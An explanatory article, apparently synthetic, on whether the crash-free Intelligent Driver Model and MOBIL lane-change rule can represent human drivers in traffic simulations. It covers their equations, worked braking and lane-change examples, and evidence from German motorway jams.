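# Whether crash-free driver models (the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL) can stand in for human drivers in traffic simulation

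## What simulated drivers are used for

A microscopic traffic simulation is a computer model of a road in which each vehicle moves separately. Highway engineers use them to study queues, junctions and roadworks, and developers of automated cars use them to test software before it reaches a public road. The US Federal Highway Administration's guidelines, *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2019), define the method as the modelling of individual vehicle movements "on a second or sub-second basis".

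Each simulated vehicle needs a driver model, a rule that turns the vehicle's surroundings into an acceleration or a lane change. Two such rules have become standard. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000, is a car-following model. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. *Beyond corridor averages* (Bishi, Bowman and Miller, 2026) describes it as the most widely used continuous-time car-following model. MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), which Arne Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, is a lane-change rule that compares the accelerations a car-following model predicts with and without the change.

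The Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL are designed to avoid collisions, but people do collide, so whether the models can stand in for human drivers depends on what the simulation is for. Researchers may use simulated drivers to reproduce traffic flow and jams, to surround an automated car under test with plausible traffic, or to predict how many crashes to expect. The last use requires simulated drivers that crash about as often as people do.

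In every use, the simulation advances in small time steps. For example, a car might be travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 metres behind another travelling at 27 m/s. The program passes these numbers to the driver model, which returns an acceleration, such as −1 m/s² for mild braking. Over a tenth of a second, the follower slows to 29.9 m/s and covers 2.995 metres, the leader covers 2.7 metres, and the gap shrinks to 39.705 metres. The program does the same for every other vehicle and starts the next step from the new positions. Bishi and colleagues compared this simple method with more elaborate numerical methods and found that accuracy varied by less than one per cent, while the simple method ran two to three times as fast.

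### Reproducing traffic flow

Traffic engineers mostly use simulated drivers to predict the effects of a change, such as what would happen to the evening queue if the road gained a lane or a flood closed one. In the procedure FHWA lays out, the analyst first adjusts the model until it reproduces the throughput and travel times observed on the existing road, then codes in the proposed change. Because the simulation contains randomness, the analyst runs each version several times and tests whether the difference between versions is larger than chance would produce.

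Bishi and colleagues simulated twelve hours of traffic on 1.4 km of northbound US-101 in California, four lanes with two on-ramps, with the IDM controlling every car's speed. They compared the result with measurements from detectors in the road. Over 15-minute intervals, the typical error was about 1.8% for flow and 16% for speed. The flow figure slightly overstates the driver model's accuracy, because the team fed cars onto the road at the rates the detectors had counted, and cars that enter a 1.4 km stretch of motorway soon leave it. The speed error was 16% even though the desired speeds also came from the measurements. Totals across lanes also hide larger errors. At the last detector station, the error was 2.4% for all lanes together and 13.3% for the slow lane alone.

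Researchers also use IDM and MOBIL as a baseline for testing new driving rules. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *FORESEE*, tested whether cars that exchange positions and speeds by radio could choose their lanes better by looking up to 500 metres ahead. They simulated a 5 km motorway with three lanes in each direction. The IDM controlled the speed of every car and truck, and MOBIL handled the lane changes of drivers without the radio data. Car drivers wanted to travel at about 120 km/h and truck drivers at about 80 km/h. With 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the average speed was 87.2 km/h under MOBIL and 91.7 km/h under the new rule.

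That gain of 4.5 km/h comes from a comparison of two lane-change rules. It applies to real motorways only to the extent that MOBIL changes lanes as people do, and the comparison used MOBIL's fully altruistic setting, in which drivers give the effect on the cars behind them as much weight as their own advantage. Still, work of this kind needs only aggregate speeds, flows and queues to be accurate, so individual simulated cars don't have to match particular drivers.

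### Surrounding a planner under test

For example, a tester might want to know whether an automated car's *planner*, the software that chooses its path and speed, can merge onto a motorway. The automated car, called the *ego vehicle*, is coming down a slip road at 20 m/s, and a van is approaching from behind in the nearest motorway lane at 25 m/s. The van and everything else on the road are called *background traffic*.

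The easiest way to find out is an open-loop test. The planner receives a recording of a human driver making this merge and proposes a path, and the tester measures how far that path is from the human's. Nothing on the road responds to the proposal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose testbed *AETHER* rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes, object that such a test misses how a planner's errors accumulate and affect the traffic around it. In a *closed-loop test*, the ego vehicle drives the proposed path. The simulation moves it along for a fraction of a second, works out the view from the new position and passes that to the planner, which plans again. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a benchmark for planners, the vehicles update ten times a second. A planner that hesitates on the slip road then has less of it left in which to merge.

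In the recording, the human driver accelerated briskly and pulled in well ahead of the van, so the van's driver did not need to brake. Suppose the planner merges at the same spot but more slowly. Under *log replay* the van repeats its recorded movement whatever the ego vehicle does, so it runs into the back of the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues illustrate AETHER with a similar case, in which a replayed vehicle hits an ego vehicle that has slowed down. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, regard some collisions under log replay as effectively unavoidable, so they report *at-fault collisions*, those the scoring rules attribute to the ego vehicle, separately from the total.

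In *reactive traffic*, the van has a driver model. As the gap closes, the IDM brakes harder and the van drops back. AETHER combines the two approaches. A vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then the IDM brakes, and afterwards the vehicle returns to its recorded timetable. The IDM supplies only acceleration, so the steering has to come from elsewhere. Cornelisse and colleagues send their IDM cars along the centre line of a lane. Simulators can add MOBIL to model lane changes.

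Log replay still has advantages, since it uses trajectories that people really drove and gives every planner exactly the same traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive vehicles for training but log replay for testing, on the ground that test results with reactive vehicles would depend on both the ego vehicle's performance and the accuracy of the model moving the others. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that also uses log replay, acknowledges that its background vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle, but warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. A tester must therefore choose between recorded movements, which fit only the original situation, and reactive movements, which are only as good as the rule that generates them.

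Many testers use rule-based driver models for background traffic. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) places planners that work directly from camera images among background cars that IDM and MOBIL control together. At each step, the simulator renders the camera views, the planner predicts the ego vehicle's path, and the background cars react. A difficulty setting varies the lighting, traffic density and aggressiveness of the background cars, up to sudden braking and sharp cut-ins. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos of roadworks into simulations, takes its reactive traffic from nuPlan, an established planning benchmark whose background cars follow the IDM.

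A simulated driver has to do more in planner tests than in traffic-flow studies, because it must respond sensibly when the planner makes manoeuvres that no human made in the recorded traffic. A crash-free driver may make a reckless planner look competent, because it brakes in time for every merge, however aggressive.

### Predicting how often crashes happen

Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Crashes are rare per kilometre driven, though, which makes them hard to study. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study recorded 100 instrumented cars for a year, over roughly 2 million miles. After processing its data, Li and colleagues obtained 180 usable conflict sequences, including near-crashes. A simulation can cover the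 same distance without putting anyone at risk. But its *crash rate*, the number of crashes per distance driven, can stand in for the real one only if the simulated drivers crash about as often as people do, and for similar reasons.

Drivers in the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) were never meant to crash. *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of Treiber and Kesting's textbook on traffic flow, requires that a car-following model produce no accidents, meaning negative gaps, where the front of one car has passed through the rear of the next. A driver model is *crash-free* under a given set of conditions if its equations never let the gap to the car ahead reach zero under those conditions. For single-lane traffic, the chapter recommends the IDM as probably the simplest accident-free model with realistic accelerations.

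Even the most careful human driver runs a small risk on every trip of looking away, misjudging a closing speed or braking late, and over enough kilometres those risks add up to crashes. An IDM car has no such risk. At every step the rule receives the exact gap and speed difference, and the car responds immediately because the IDM contains no explicit reaction time. Treiber and Kesting write that the model describes adaptive cruise control, the system that automatically keeps a car's distance, more closely than it describes a human driver. If a million simulated kilometres pass without a rear-end crash under the stated conditions, that result follows from the equations and is not evidence about real roads.

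Treiber and colleagues found that simulated drivers who anticipate can drive smoothly and without accidents even when their reaction time exceeds the usual *time headway* (the gap divided by the follower's speed). A model can therefore include a human reaction delay and remain crash-free. Treiber and Kesting deliberately leave out the occasional serious mistake because, they argue, traffic-flow models describe normal conditions, whereas accidents almost always come from exceptional errors.

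Risk researchers nevertheless use IDM cars to produce dangerous situations. Li, Zhong and their co-authors wanted to train a model that scores how dangerous a moment of driving is. They had few real conflicts to train on, so they added simulated ones from MetaDrive, an open driving simulator. The IDM controlled both the ego vehicle and the surrounding cars. The conflicts were unscripted and arose as the cars met on ten combinations of road layout and traffic density, with layouts that included junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps. The team kept the 15 seconds before each impact. The IDM cars collided sometimes at an angle and sometimes from behind, which suggests that the model's crash-free behaviour depends heavily on the stated conditions.

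Simulated conflicts worked poorly as a replacement for real ones in training the risk model, but they helped when real ones were scarce. The team tested the model on real driving and scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer false alarms while catching at least 90% of dangerous events. Trained only on simulated conflicts, the model scored about 0.20, which they call near chance. Trained on a small set of real conflicts, it scored 0.71, and adding simulated ones raised this to about 0.84. With many real conflicts, adding simulated ones made almost no difference. The researchers attribute these limits to differences between simulated and natural driving. Their task was also easier than one that requires IDM cars to have conflicts at a realistic rate, since they only needed the conflicts to resemble real ones.

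Researchers disagree about what should drive the simulated car. Some think crash-free models suffice, because a simulation of normal traffic needs plausible, predictable drivers and can leave out exceptional mistakes. Others think simulated drivers must be able to err. In *From Existing Accident-Free Car-Following Models to Colliding Vehicles*, Hamdar and Mahmassani (2008) looked for models that could capture both congestion and accident-prone behaviour. A third view is that driver models should be learned from recordings of real traffic, and *nuPlan-R* moves in that direction by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned model.

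## How the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL work

The Intelligent Driver Model is a car-following model that computes a car's acceleration with a single equation. To evaluate a lane change, MOBIL runs the same model again with the cars placed as they would be after the change.

### The acceleration equation

In Treiber and Kesting's textbook, the IDM equation is

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

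Here v is the car's speed, s is the actual gap and d is the desired gap, meaning the gap the simulated driver would like to have at that moment. The desired gap has a formula of its own:

d = s₀ + max(0, vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab)))

The symbol Δv stands for the car's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, so it is positive when the car is closing in. The "max" stops the desired gap from falling below s₀ when the car ahead is pulling away fast. The other symbols are parameters, constants that describe a driving style. Treiber and Kesting suggest these values:

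| Symbol | Meaning | Motorway | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h | 54 km/h |
| T | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| s₀ | Minimum gap, which remains even at a standstill | 2 m | 2 m |
| δ | Exponent that sets how late the acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed | 4 | 4 |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable deceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

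Only the desired speed differs between the two columns. Treiber and Kesting reason that someone who drives aggressively on a motorway presumably also does so in town.

On an empty road the gap s is very large, so d/s is close to zero and the equation reduces to the free-road term, a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ]. With a desired speed of 120 km/h, a car accelerates from rest at the full 1 m/s². It has 94% of that acceleration at 60 km/h, about half at 100 km/h, and none at 120 km/h. Reaching 100 km/h from rest takes about 32 seconds with the motorway values. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used a lower maximum of 0.73 m/s², which gives 45 seconds. They acknowledged that an average car can do it in 10 to 20 seconds, but thought 45 seconds typical of everyday driving.

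The free-road term makes a car brake too hard when it is going faster than its desired speed. Suppose a car doing 120 km/h enters a stretch where the speed limit, and so the car's desired speed, drops to 80 km/h. The ratio v/v₀ is 1.5, its fourth power is about 5.1, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² even with nothing in its way. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) replaces the term, for speeds above the desired speed, with one that never exceeds the comfortable deceleration b.

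When the car follows another at the same speed, Δv is zero and the desired gap is s₀ + vT. At 60 km/h that is 18.7 metres, 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in one second. The actual gap settles where the urge to accelerate and the urge to keep a distance cancel out, which happens at

equilibrium gap = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ)

At 60 km/h this comes to 19.3 metres, close to the desired gap. At 100 km/h it is 41 metres against a desired 30, and at 110 km/h it is 60 metres against 33. T therefore equals the real time gap only in fairly slow traffic. At 100 km/h, the car keeps a time gap of about 1.5 seconds although T is 1.0. A following IDM car never quite reaches its desired speed, however far back it drops.

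Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, give a variant of the equation that narrows these gaps without adding a parameter. They kept the original for simplicity, but noted that some drivers do leave a longer gap when they follow another car near their desired speed. The textbook develops the variant into an "Improved Intelligent Driver Model". Papers that report using "the IDM" may therefore differ in how closely their cars follow at motorway speeds.

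The last term of the desired gap, v × Δv / (2√(ab)), matters when the two cars' speeds differ. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 32 metres. If the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, the term adds 61 metres, making the desired gap 93 metres. The simulated driver begins to brake while still far away, because the equation compares the actual gap with this longer distance. If the car ahead is faster, the term is negative and the desired gap shrinks.

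A small gap produces braking even when the speeds are equal, because d/s is large. Without the free-road term, the braking is a × (s₀ + vT)²/s², so halving the gap quadruples it. Treiber and colleagues compare this to the repulsion between electric charges, which also varies with the inverse square of the distance. At ordinary parameter values, the rule brings a car back to its equilibrium gap without oscillating, but it also makes IDM cars overreact when another car cuts in.

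Because each parameter has a plain meaning, modellers can describe different drivers by changing the numbers. Kesting and colleagues define a normal, a timid and an aggressive car driver, as well as a truck driver. The timid driver has a desired speed of 100 km/h, a desired time gap of 1.8 seconds and a comfortable braking rate of 1 m/s². For the aggressive driver, these values are 140 km/h, 1.0 second and 3 m/s². Kesting and colleagues suggest varying individual drivers around such averages, for instance by 20%, and they also let each driver change over time. After a while in a jam, a driver's desired time gap gradually rises to as much as 1.8 times its usual value, with an adjustment time of about five minutes.

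The Intelligent Driver Model has no single standard set of parameter values. The textbook gives a motorway time gap of 1.0 second, which the 2008 chapter assigns to aggressive drivers, while German authorities recommend 1.8 seconds. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a page that accompanies an online simulator, lists a maximum acceleration of 0.3 m/s², although it puts realistic values at 0.8 to 2.5 m/s². The low value encourages the stop-and-go waves that the simulator is meant to demonstrate. In a test of automated cars, the same value would make traffic very sluggish.

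### The braking strategy

The IDM is known for avoiding collisions because of how it brakes for slower or stationary objects. The simplest case is a stationary obstacle, such as a stopped car or a red light, which simulators usually represent as a stationary virtual vehicle of zero length at the stop line. The speed difference Δv then equals the car's own speed v.

A car that brakes at a constant rate from speed v stops within a distance s if it decelerates at v²/2s. Anything less and it hits the obstacle. Treiber and Kesting call this the kinematic deceleration; "needed deceleration" is a plainer name. To isolate the braking strategy, they drop the free-road term and the s₀ + vT part of the desired gap. What remains of the desired gap is v²/(2√(ab)), so the car's deceleration is

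a × (d/s)² = v⁴ / (4bs²) = (v²/2s)² / b

The maximum acceleration a cancels out, and the car's braking rate equals the square of the deceleration it needs to stop in time, divided by the comfortable deceleration b. If b is 1.5 m/s², a car that needs 3 m/s² brakes at 6 m/s², twice what it needs. A car that needs only 0.75 m/s² brakes at about 0.38 m/s², half of what it needs.

Both departures correct themselves. A car that brakes harder than necessary sheds speed early, so the deceleration it still needs falls. A car that brakes too gently uses up its distance, and the needed deceleration rises. Writing k for the needed deceleration v²/2s, and using the fact that the gap shrinks at speed v, Treiber and Kesting obtain

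rate of change of k = (v/s) × k × (1 − k/b)

The right-hand side is negative when the needed deceleration k is larger than the comfortable deceleration b, and positive when k is smaller, so k moves towards b in both cases. A simulated driver in an emergency therefore brakes hard until the situation is manageable, then finishes the stop at a comfortable rate.

Treiber and colleagues considered replacing the square on d/s in the braking term with a different exponent, and found that the self-correction disappears when the exponent is 1 or less. At 1, the car brakes at the needed deceleration and never builds up a margin. Below 1, it brakes too weakly when the needed deceleration exceeds b. They credit the self-correcting braking rule with making the model collision-free.

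A red light in town shows the full equation at work. A car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s), which is also its desired speed, when a light 60 metres ahead turns red. With the city values, the calculation goes as follows:

- The needed deceleration is 15² / (2 × 60), or about 1.9 m/s². This is more than the comfortable 1.5, so the car should brake harder than it needs to.
- The braking strategy alone gives 1.9² / 1.5, or about 2.3 m/s².
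- In the full equation, the desired gap is 2 + 15 + 15²/(2√1.5), or about 109 metres. Dividing by the actual 60 metres and squaring gives 3.3.
- The free-road term contributes nothing, because the car is already at its desired speed. The car brakes at about 3.3 m/s².

The full model brakes about 1 m/s² harder than the stripped-down strategy because the desired gap also includes the 17 metres of ordinary following distance. After two seconds, the car has slowed to about 37 km/h and has 35 metres left. It now needs to brake at about 1.5 m/s² to stop in that distance, and it is braking at about 1.8. The car keeps easing off the brakes and stops 2 metres short of the line. If the light had been 120 metres away, the car would have needed 0.9 m/s² and started braking at about 0.8.

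Treiber and Kesting plot this stop for different values of b. The driver who is comfortable with only 1 m/s² brakes hardest at the start, at about 4.7 m/s² with the city values, because a sudden red light is an emergency by that driver's standards. The driver who is comfortable with 4 m/s² begins at about 1.5 m/s², less than the stop requires, and has to brake harder closer to the line. A low b therefore describes a driver who anticipates, braking early and gently when the road allows it and very firmly when it does not.

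If a car stops with a gap slightly smaller than s₀, the equation still gives a negative acceleration, and the car would start to reverse. Most real drivers would stay where they were, so *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* recommends setting the speed to zero whenever the next time step would make it negative.

### Gipps's safe speed

An older model avoids collisions more directly. Gipps (1981), in *A behavioural car-following model for computer simulation*, assumed that each driver limits how hard they are willing to brake and accelerate. In the simplified version that Treiber and Kesting present, the driver also prepares for the car ahead to brake to a halt without warning.

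Suppose every car brakes at a constant rate b. A leader moving at speed u then stops within u²/2b. The follower first travels for a reaction time Δt at its current speed v, and then needs another v²/2b. If the follower is to stop at least s₀ behind the leader, the gap must satisfy

s ≥ s₀ + vΔt + v²/2b − u²/2b

The highest speed that meets this condition is the safe speed:

safe speed = −bΔt + √(b²Δt² + u² + 2b(s − s₀))

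Once every reaction time, the program sets the follower's new speed to the lowest of the safe speed, the desired speed, and the current speed plus what the car can gain at its fixed acceleration.

The IDM avoids crashes because its braking increases quickly enough as the gap closes, without calculating a maximum safe speed. Gipps's condition is easier to check and includes a reaction time, which the IDM lacks, but it produces jerky driving. In ordinary traffic, cars in the simplified Gipps model can only accelerate at a fixed rate, hold their speed or brake at a fixed rate, and Treiber and Kesting call the result excessively "robotic".

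At the red light, with the textbook's city values for Gipps's model (a reaction time of 1.1 seconds and braking at 1.0 m/s²), the safe speed 60 metres from the line is 9.7 m/s. The Gipps car slows from 15 m/s to 9.7 m/s in a single step, which amounts to braking at 4.8 m/s², and then brakes at roughly 1 m/s². The IDM car starts braking at 3.3 m/s² and eases off smoothly.

Gipps's model also uses one number, b, for both comfortable and maximum braking. If b is the hardest braking the car can manage, the model is accident-free but every stop is an emergency stop. If b is a comfortable rate, a car can run into a leader that brakes harder than b, which may happen when the leader has different parameters or follows a different model. In the IDM, braking settles towards b but can be much harder.

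Treiber and colleagues also objected that, without random fluctuations, Gipps's model and a related one by Stefan Krauss show no traffic instabilities, so small disturbances do not grow into jams. A simulation in the later textbook weakens this objection, because the simplified Gipps model produces stop-and-go waves upstream of a motorway slip road. The textbook describes the results as good for such a simple model and says that several commercial simulators use modified versions. SUMO, an open-source simulator for whole road networks, used Krauss's model when Kesting and colleagues surveyed the field in 2008.

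### MOBIL's two criteria

Neither car-following model includes lane changes. Kesting and colleagues divide a lane change into three stages. A driver may know well in advance which lane leads to an upcoming exit, and may then speed up or slow down to line up with a gap. Finally, the driver decides whether to move over at that instant. MOBIL models only this last decision. In their 2010 paper, Treiber and Kesting deliberately leave out the preparation, along with rules such as the ban on overtaking on the right, to keep the model as simple as possible.

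In MOBIL, a lane change depends on the accelerations of up to three drivers: the one who may change lane, the new follower, who would be behind that car in the target lane, and the old follower, who is behind it now. The car changes lane only if their accelerations with and without the change pass two tests.

The safety criterion protects the new follower. After the change, that driver must not have to brake harder than a set limit:

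new follower's acceleration after the change ≥ −(safe limit)

Kesting and colleagues put the limit at about 4 m/s². The criterion implies a minimum gap that depends on the speeds, though it doesn't state one. With the textbook's motorway values for every driver, a car changing lanes at 25 m/s needs a gap of about 45 metres behind it if the new follower is doing 30 m/s. If the new follower is also doing 25 m/s, 12.5 metres is enough, which is half a second at that speed. If the new follower is doing 20 m/s, MOBIL would allow a gap of less than a metre, because the IDM takes into account that the gap will widen. Older rules based only on the size of the gap don't account for these differences.

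Since the limit applies to braking that the car-following model prescribes, Kesting and colleagues argue that lane changes cannot cause crashes as long as that model is crash-free, which is a substantial condition.

The incentive criterion decides whether the change is worth making. If a driver's gain is the acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it, the criterion reads:

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

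MOBIL uses acceleration to measure how good a lane is. A driver stuck behind a truck has a low or negative acceleration, and one with a clear road ahead has a high one. The measure depends on both distance and speed, so a driver may stay in the current lane if the next lane has a longer gap but a slower car ahead.

The threshold stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial advantage, and lowering it produces more lane changes, as Molina-Masegosa and colleagues note. For countries where drivers must keep right, modellers add a constant that makes moves to the left harder and moves to the right easier. A driver in a middle lane who could gain by moving either way chooses the side with the larger incentive.

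The conference paper *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009) presents the politeness factor, p, as the model's novel feature. At p = 0 the driver ignores everybody else, and according to Treiber and Kesting (2010), most other lane-change models correspond to this setting. The model minimises overall braking, as its name describes, only at p = 1, the fully altruistic setting. *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (Georgantas, 2016) describes drivers with p above 1 who accept a disadvantage to themselves if the change helps the cars behind enough.

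Politeness can also make a slower driver move aside for a faster car close behind, without a separate rule for making way. The sum includes the faster car's gain from a clear lane as the old follower's gain, which can be enough to justify the lane change.

MOBIL has no explicit safety check for the car that changes lane. Georgantas argues that the incentive criterion provides one, because even a completely selfish driver moves only into a lane that allows more acceleration, or requires less braking, than the present one. This is strictly true only for selfish drivers, because when p is above zero, a large benefit to the followers can outweigh the driver's own loss, and the driver may move into a lane that requires harder braking. The program must also recognise a car directly alongside, where the gap is negative, and return an acceleration low enough to rule out the change.

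The same comparison of braking with a limit also works for other yes-or-no decisions. Kesting and colleagues apply it to a traffic light that turns amber when a car is 50 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. With their IDM values for a normal driver, the car would have to start braking at 3.6 m/s², so it stops if the limit is 4 m/s² but drives on if the limit is 2 m/s².

### A lane change step by step

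A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway, 40 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. The lane to its left is clear ahead, but a third car is approaching from behind in that lane at 30 m/s. No car is close behind the first car in its own lane. All three drivers have the textbook's motorway values, the safe limit is 4 m/s², and the threshold is 0.2 m/s².

Behind the slow car, the driver would have to brake at 3.1 m/s², while the clear lane would allow an acceleration of 0.7 m/s². The driver's own gain from changing lanes is therefore 3.8 m/s².

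Suppose the third car would be 40 metres behind after the change and closing at 5 m/s. Its desired gap is then the 93 metres worked out earlier. Dividing 93 by 40 and squaring the result gives 5.4. The free-road term offsets this by 0.3 m/s², so the car would have to brake at about 5.1 m/s². That exceeds the limit, so MOBIL does not allow the change, however much the driver would gain. At a gap of 50 metres, the third car would have to brake at only about 3.1 m/s², which meets the safety criterion.

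*StylePredict* (2020), which studies driving styles from vehicles' trajectories, simulates conservative drivers with a limit of 3 m/s² and aggressive ones with a limit of 9. In this example, a limit of 3 would require a gap of 51 metres and rule out even the second case. A limit of 9 would allow the car to pull out with about 31 metres behind it. Treiber and Kesting put emergency braking at up to 10 m/s² on a dry road and about 6 on a wet one, so the third driver could not brake at 9 m/s² on a wet road, as the rule assumes.

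If the third driver is 50 metres behind, the lane change must still meet the incentive criterion. The third driver would go from accelerating at 0.3 m/s² to braking at 3.1 m/s², a loss of about 3.5. A selfish driver counts only their own gain of 3.8. A driver with a politeness of 0.5 subtracts half of the third driver's loss, which leaves about 2.1. A driver with a politeness of 1 subtracts all of it, which leaves about 0.3, just above the threshold. Drivers at all three levels of politeness change lane because the slow car ahead makes the present lane so unattractive.

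Politeness matters more when the need is less pressing. If the slow car is 80 metres ahead instead of 40, staying put means braking at only 0.3 m/s², and the own gain from moving falls to 0.95. The selfish driver still pulls out and forces the third car to brake at 3.1 m/s². At a politeness of 0.5, the sum is about −0.8, and the driver waits. The shortest gap behind at which each driver would change lane is as follows:

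| Politeness factor | Slow car 40 m ahead | Slow car 80 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 m | 45 m |
| 0.5 | 45 m | 76 m |
| 1 | 49 m | 108 m |

The 45-metre entries come from the safety criterion and the others from the incentive criterion. *StylePredict* gives its conservative drivers a politeness of 0.5 and its aggressive drivers 0, so the two groups would behave very differently when the slow car is far ahead. When it is close, they would behave identically if they shared the same safe limit. Kesting and colleagues saw realistic lane changing at a politeness of around 0.2. At that politeness, a driver 80 metres behind the slow car would pull out once the third car was 48 metres behind, only 3 metres more than a selfish driver would require.

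## The case for crash-free drivers

Defenders of crash-free driver models accept that people crash, but they argue that a simulation of ordinary traffic doesn't need to include crashes. They also argue that a test of an automated car is easier to interpret when the other cars cause no crashes. They have better evidence for the claim about ordinary traffic than for the claim about testing.

### Why flow models leave crashes out

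When Treiber and colleagues presented the IDM in 2000, they made avoiding collisions a design requirement. They also wanted the model to be simple and fast, have plausible parameter values, and reproduce every kind of congestion that road detectors had recorded.

Some earlier models produced crashes for reasons unrelated to human error. In the optimal-velocity model, which physicists used widely, a driver adjusts speed towards a value that depends only on the gap to the car ahead, ignoring whether that car is faster or slower. With typical parameters, the model's cars avoid crashes only if this adjustment takes less than about 0.9 seconds. Realistic adjustment times run from about 10 seconds in a city to 40 on a motorway. At 0.9 seconds, a car starting from rest with a desired speed of 30 m/s would accelerate at over 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration due to gravity. The crashes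 happened because the equation left out the speed difference between cars, so we could learn nothing about real roads by counting them.

Later work treats such crashes in the same way. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) tested five models on 60 recorded sequences of congested driving. The IDM never hit the car ahead, while the optimal-velocity model and a closely related model did so in two sequences, probably because neither enforces a minimum distance. *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (2019) attributes the crashes in Gipps's model to "a defect of the model itself", unrelated to the common causes of real collisions.

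The IDM also has no sensible way to continue after a crash. Its equation squares the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap, so a car whose front is two metres inside the car ahead brakes as hard as one two metres behind it.

Defenders justify leaving out real crashes with Treiber and Kesting's argument that exceptional mistakes fall outside a model of normal traffic. The requirement that models produce no accidents persists in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025), which puts collision-free behaviour first among its principles for a meaningful car-following model. The stricter version of this principle requires that spacing never fall below what drivers find comfortable in a standing queue. A looser version, for stops at traffic lights and for lane changes, allows a smaller minimum.

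This argument is convincing for the study of jams, but a model that excludes exceptional mistakes can't predict how often they happen. *On the number of freeway lanes and its positive or negative effect* (2024) notes that the non-collision principle "poses a challenge" for anyone studying accident rates.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) tested a measure of rear-end risk by simulating a scripted car braking in front of an IDM follower. A pilot run with the default parameters produced no contact, because the default driver keeps such a long gap. The main experiment therefore used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive, in 4,200 braking events from 700 starting situations. It recorded the smallest gap in each event rather than relying on crash counts alone. The paper concludes that models with built-in collision avoidance mask risk but still dominate safety evaluation by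 simulation.

### Jams on German motorways

The main evidence that the IDM works as intended comes from the same 2000 paper. Treiber and colleagues took one-minute averages of flow and speed from detectors on four stretches of German motorway, two on the A5 near Frankfurt and one each on the A8 and A9 near Munich. They fed cars into a simulated road at the rates and speeds that an upstream detector measured, and checked whether the simulated jams resembled the real ones downstream.

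The simulation had a single lane, and every car was five metres long and had the same parameters. The team created bottlenecks by raising one parameter, the desired time gap T, along part of the road. Cars that keep longer time gaps pass a given point at a lower rate, so a stretch with a high T holds up traffic much as a hill, a junction or a lane closure would.

On 6 August 1998, an incident closed a lane of the southbound A5 for about 70 minutes. To simulate the closure, the researchers raised drivers' desired time gap, T, from 1.6 to 5 seconds along one kilometre, then lowered it gradually to 2.8 seconds before restoring the normal value. Simulated traffic broke down at once, as real traffic had. The front of the jam stayed at the bottleneck while its tail grew backwards. Traffic was slow and fairly even near the closure, with waves further back. Once the bottleneck was removed, the front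 of the jam also moved backwards, at the observed 15 km/h. But the simulated waves came about every three minutes, while those in the data came about every eight.

The A8 was a harder test. On 2 November 1998, a jam formed at a steep hill, and then an incident further on closed one of the three lanes and caused a second jam. The second jam travelled back through the first without either appearing to disturb the other, and the simulation reproduced this. The team had represented the hill by raising T there, and had supplied detector data from both ends of the road. Both detectors showed free-flowing traffic until 17:50, so the data did not contain the jam on the hill, which the simulated drivers produced.

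The results for the other two roads were less favourable. With the standard parameters and the measured inflow, the simulation of the A9 showed no breakdown. The researchers concluded that this motorway carried fewer cars per lane than the A5, and raised T to 2.2 seconds on the approach and 2.5 in the bottleneck. The simulation then produced waves every 8 to 10 minutes, compared with about every 12 in the data. On the northbound A5, moving jams had passed through a stationary one. The researchers could not reproduce this satisfactorily by varying T with the measured inflow. They succeeded only by using a constant inflow and starting jams by hand.

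The agreement is therefore qualitative, and it depends on a value of T chosen separately for each road. More than a decade of further work improved the agreement in some respects. Treiber and Kesting later compared data from simulated and real detectors on the A5 and found almost quantitative agreement in how flow, speed and density are related, including the drop in flow once a jam has formed (about 15% in their simulation). The simulated waves were still shorter than real ones.

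In the 2000 paper, the researchers also reproduced the observations with a macroscopic model, which treats traffic as a fluid and has no individual cars. Because a model without drivers can produce the right jams, the IDM's success in doing so is weak evidence that its drivers behave like people. The results do support using the IDM to predict jams. They also suggest why simulating crashes matters so little for that purpose. When an incident affected the traffic, the modellers added the lane closure themselves.

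### Do human weaknesses and strengths cancel out?

Human drivers react late and misjudge distances. The IDM leaves out both, yet its traffic jams look realistic. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing proposed in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* (2004) that another omission roughly cancels these two. The IDM also leaves out the way human drivers look past the car in front and anticipate what is about to happen, which makes real traffic steadier.

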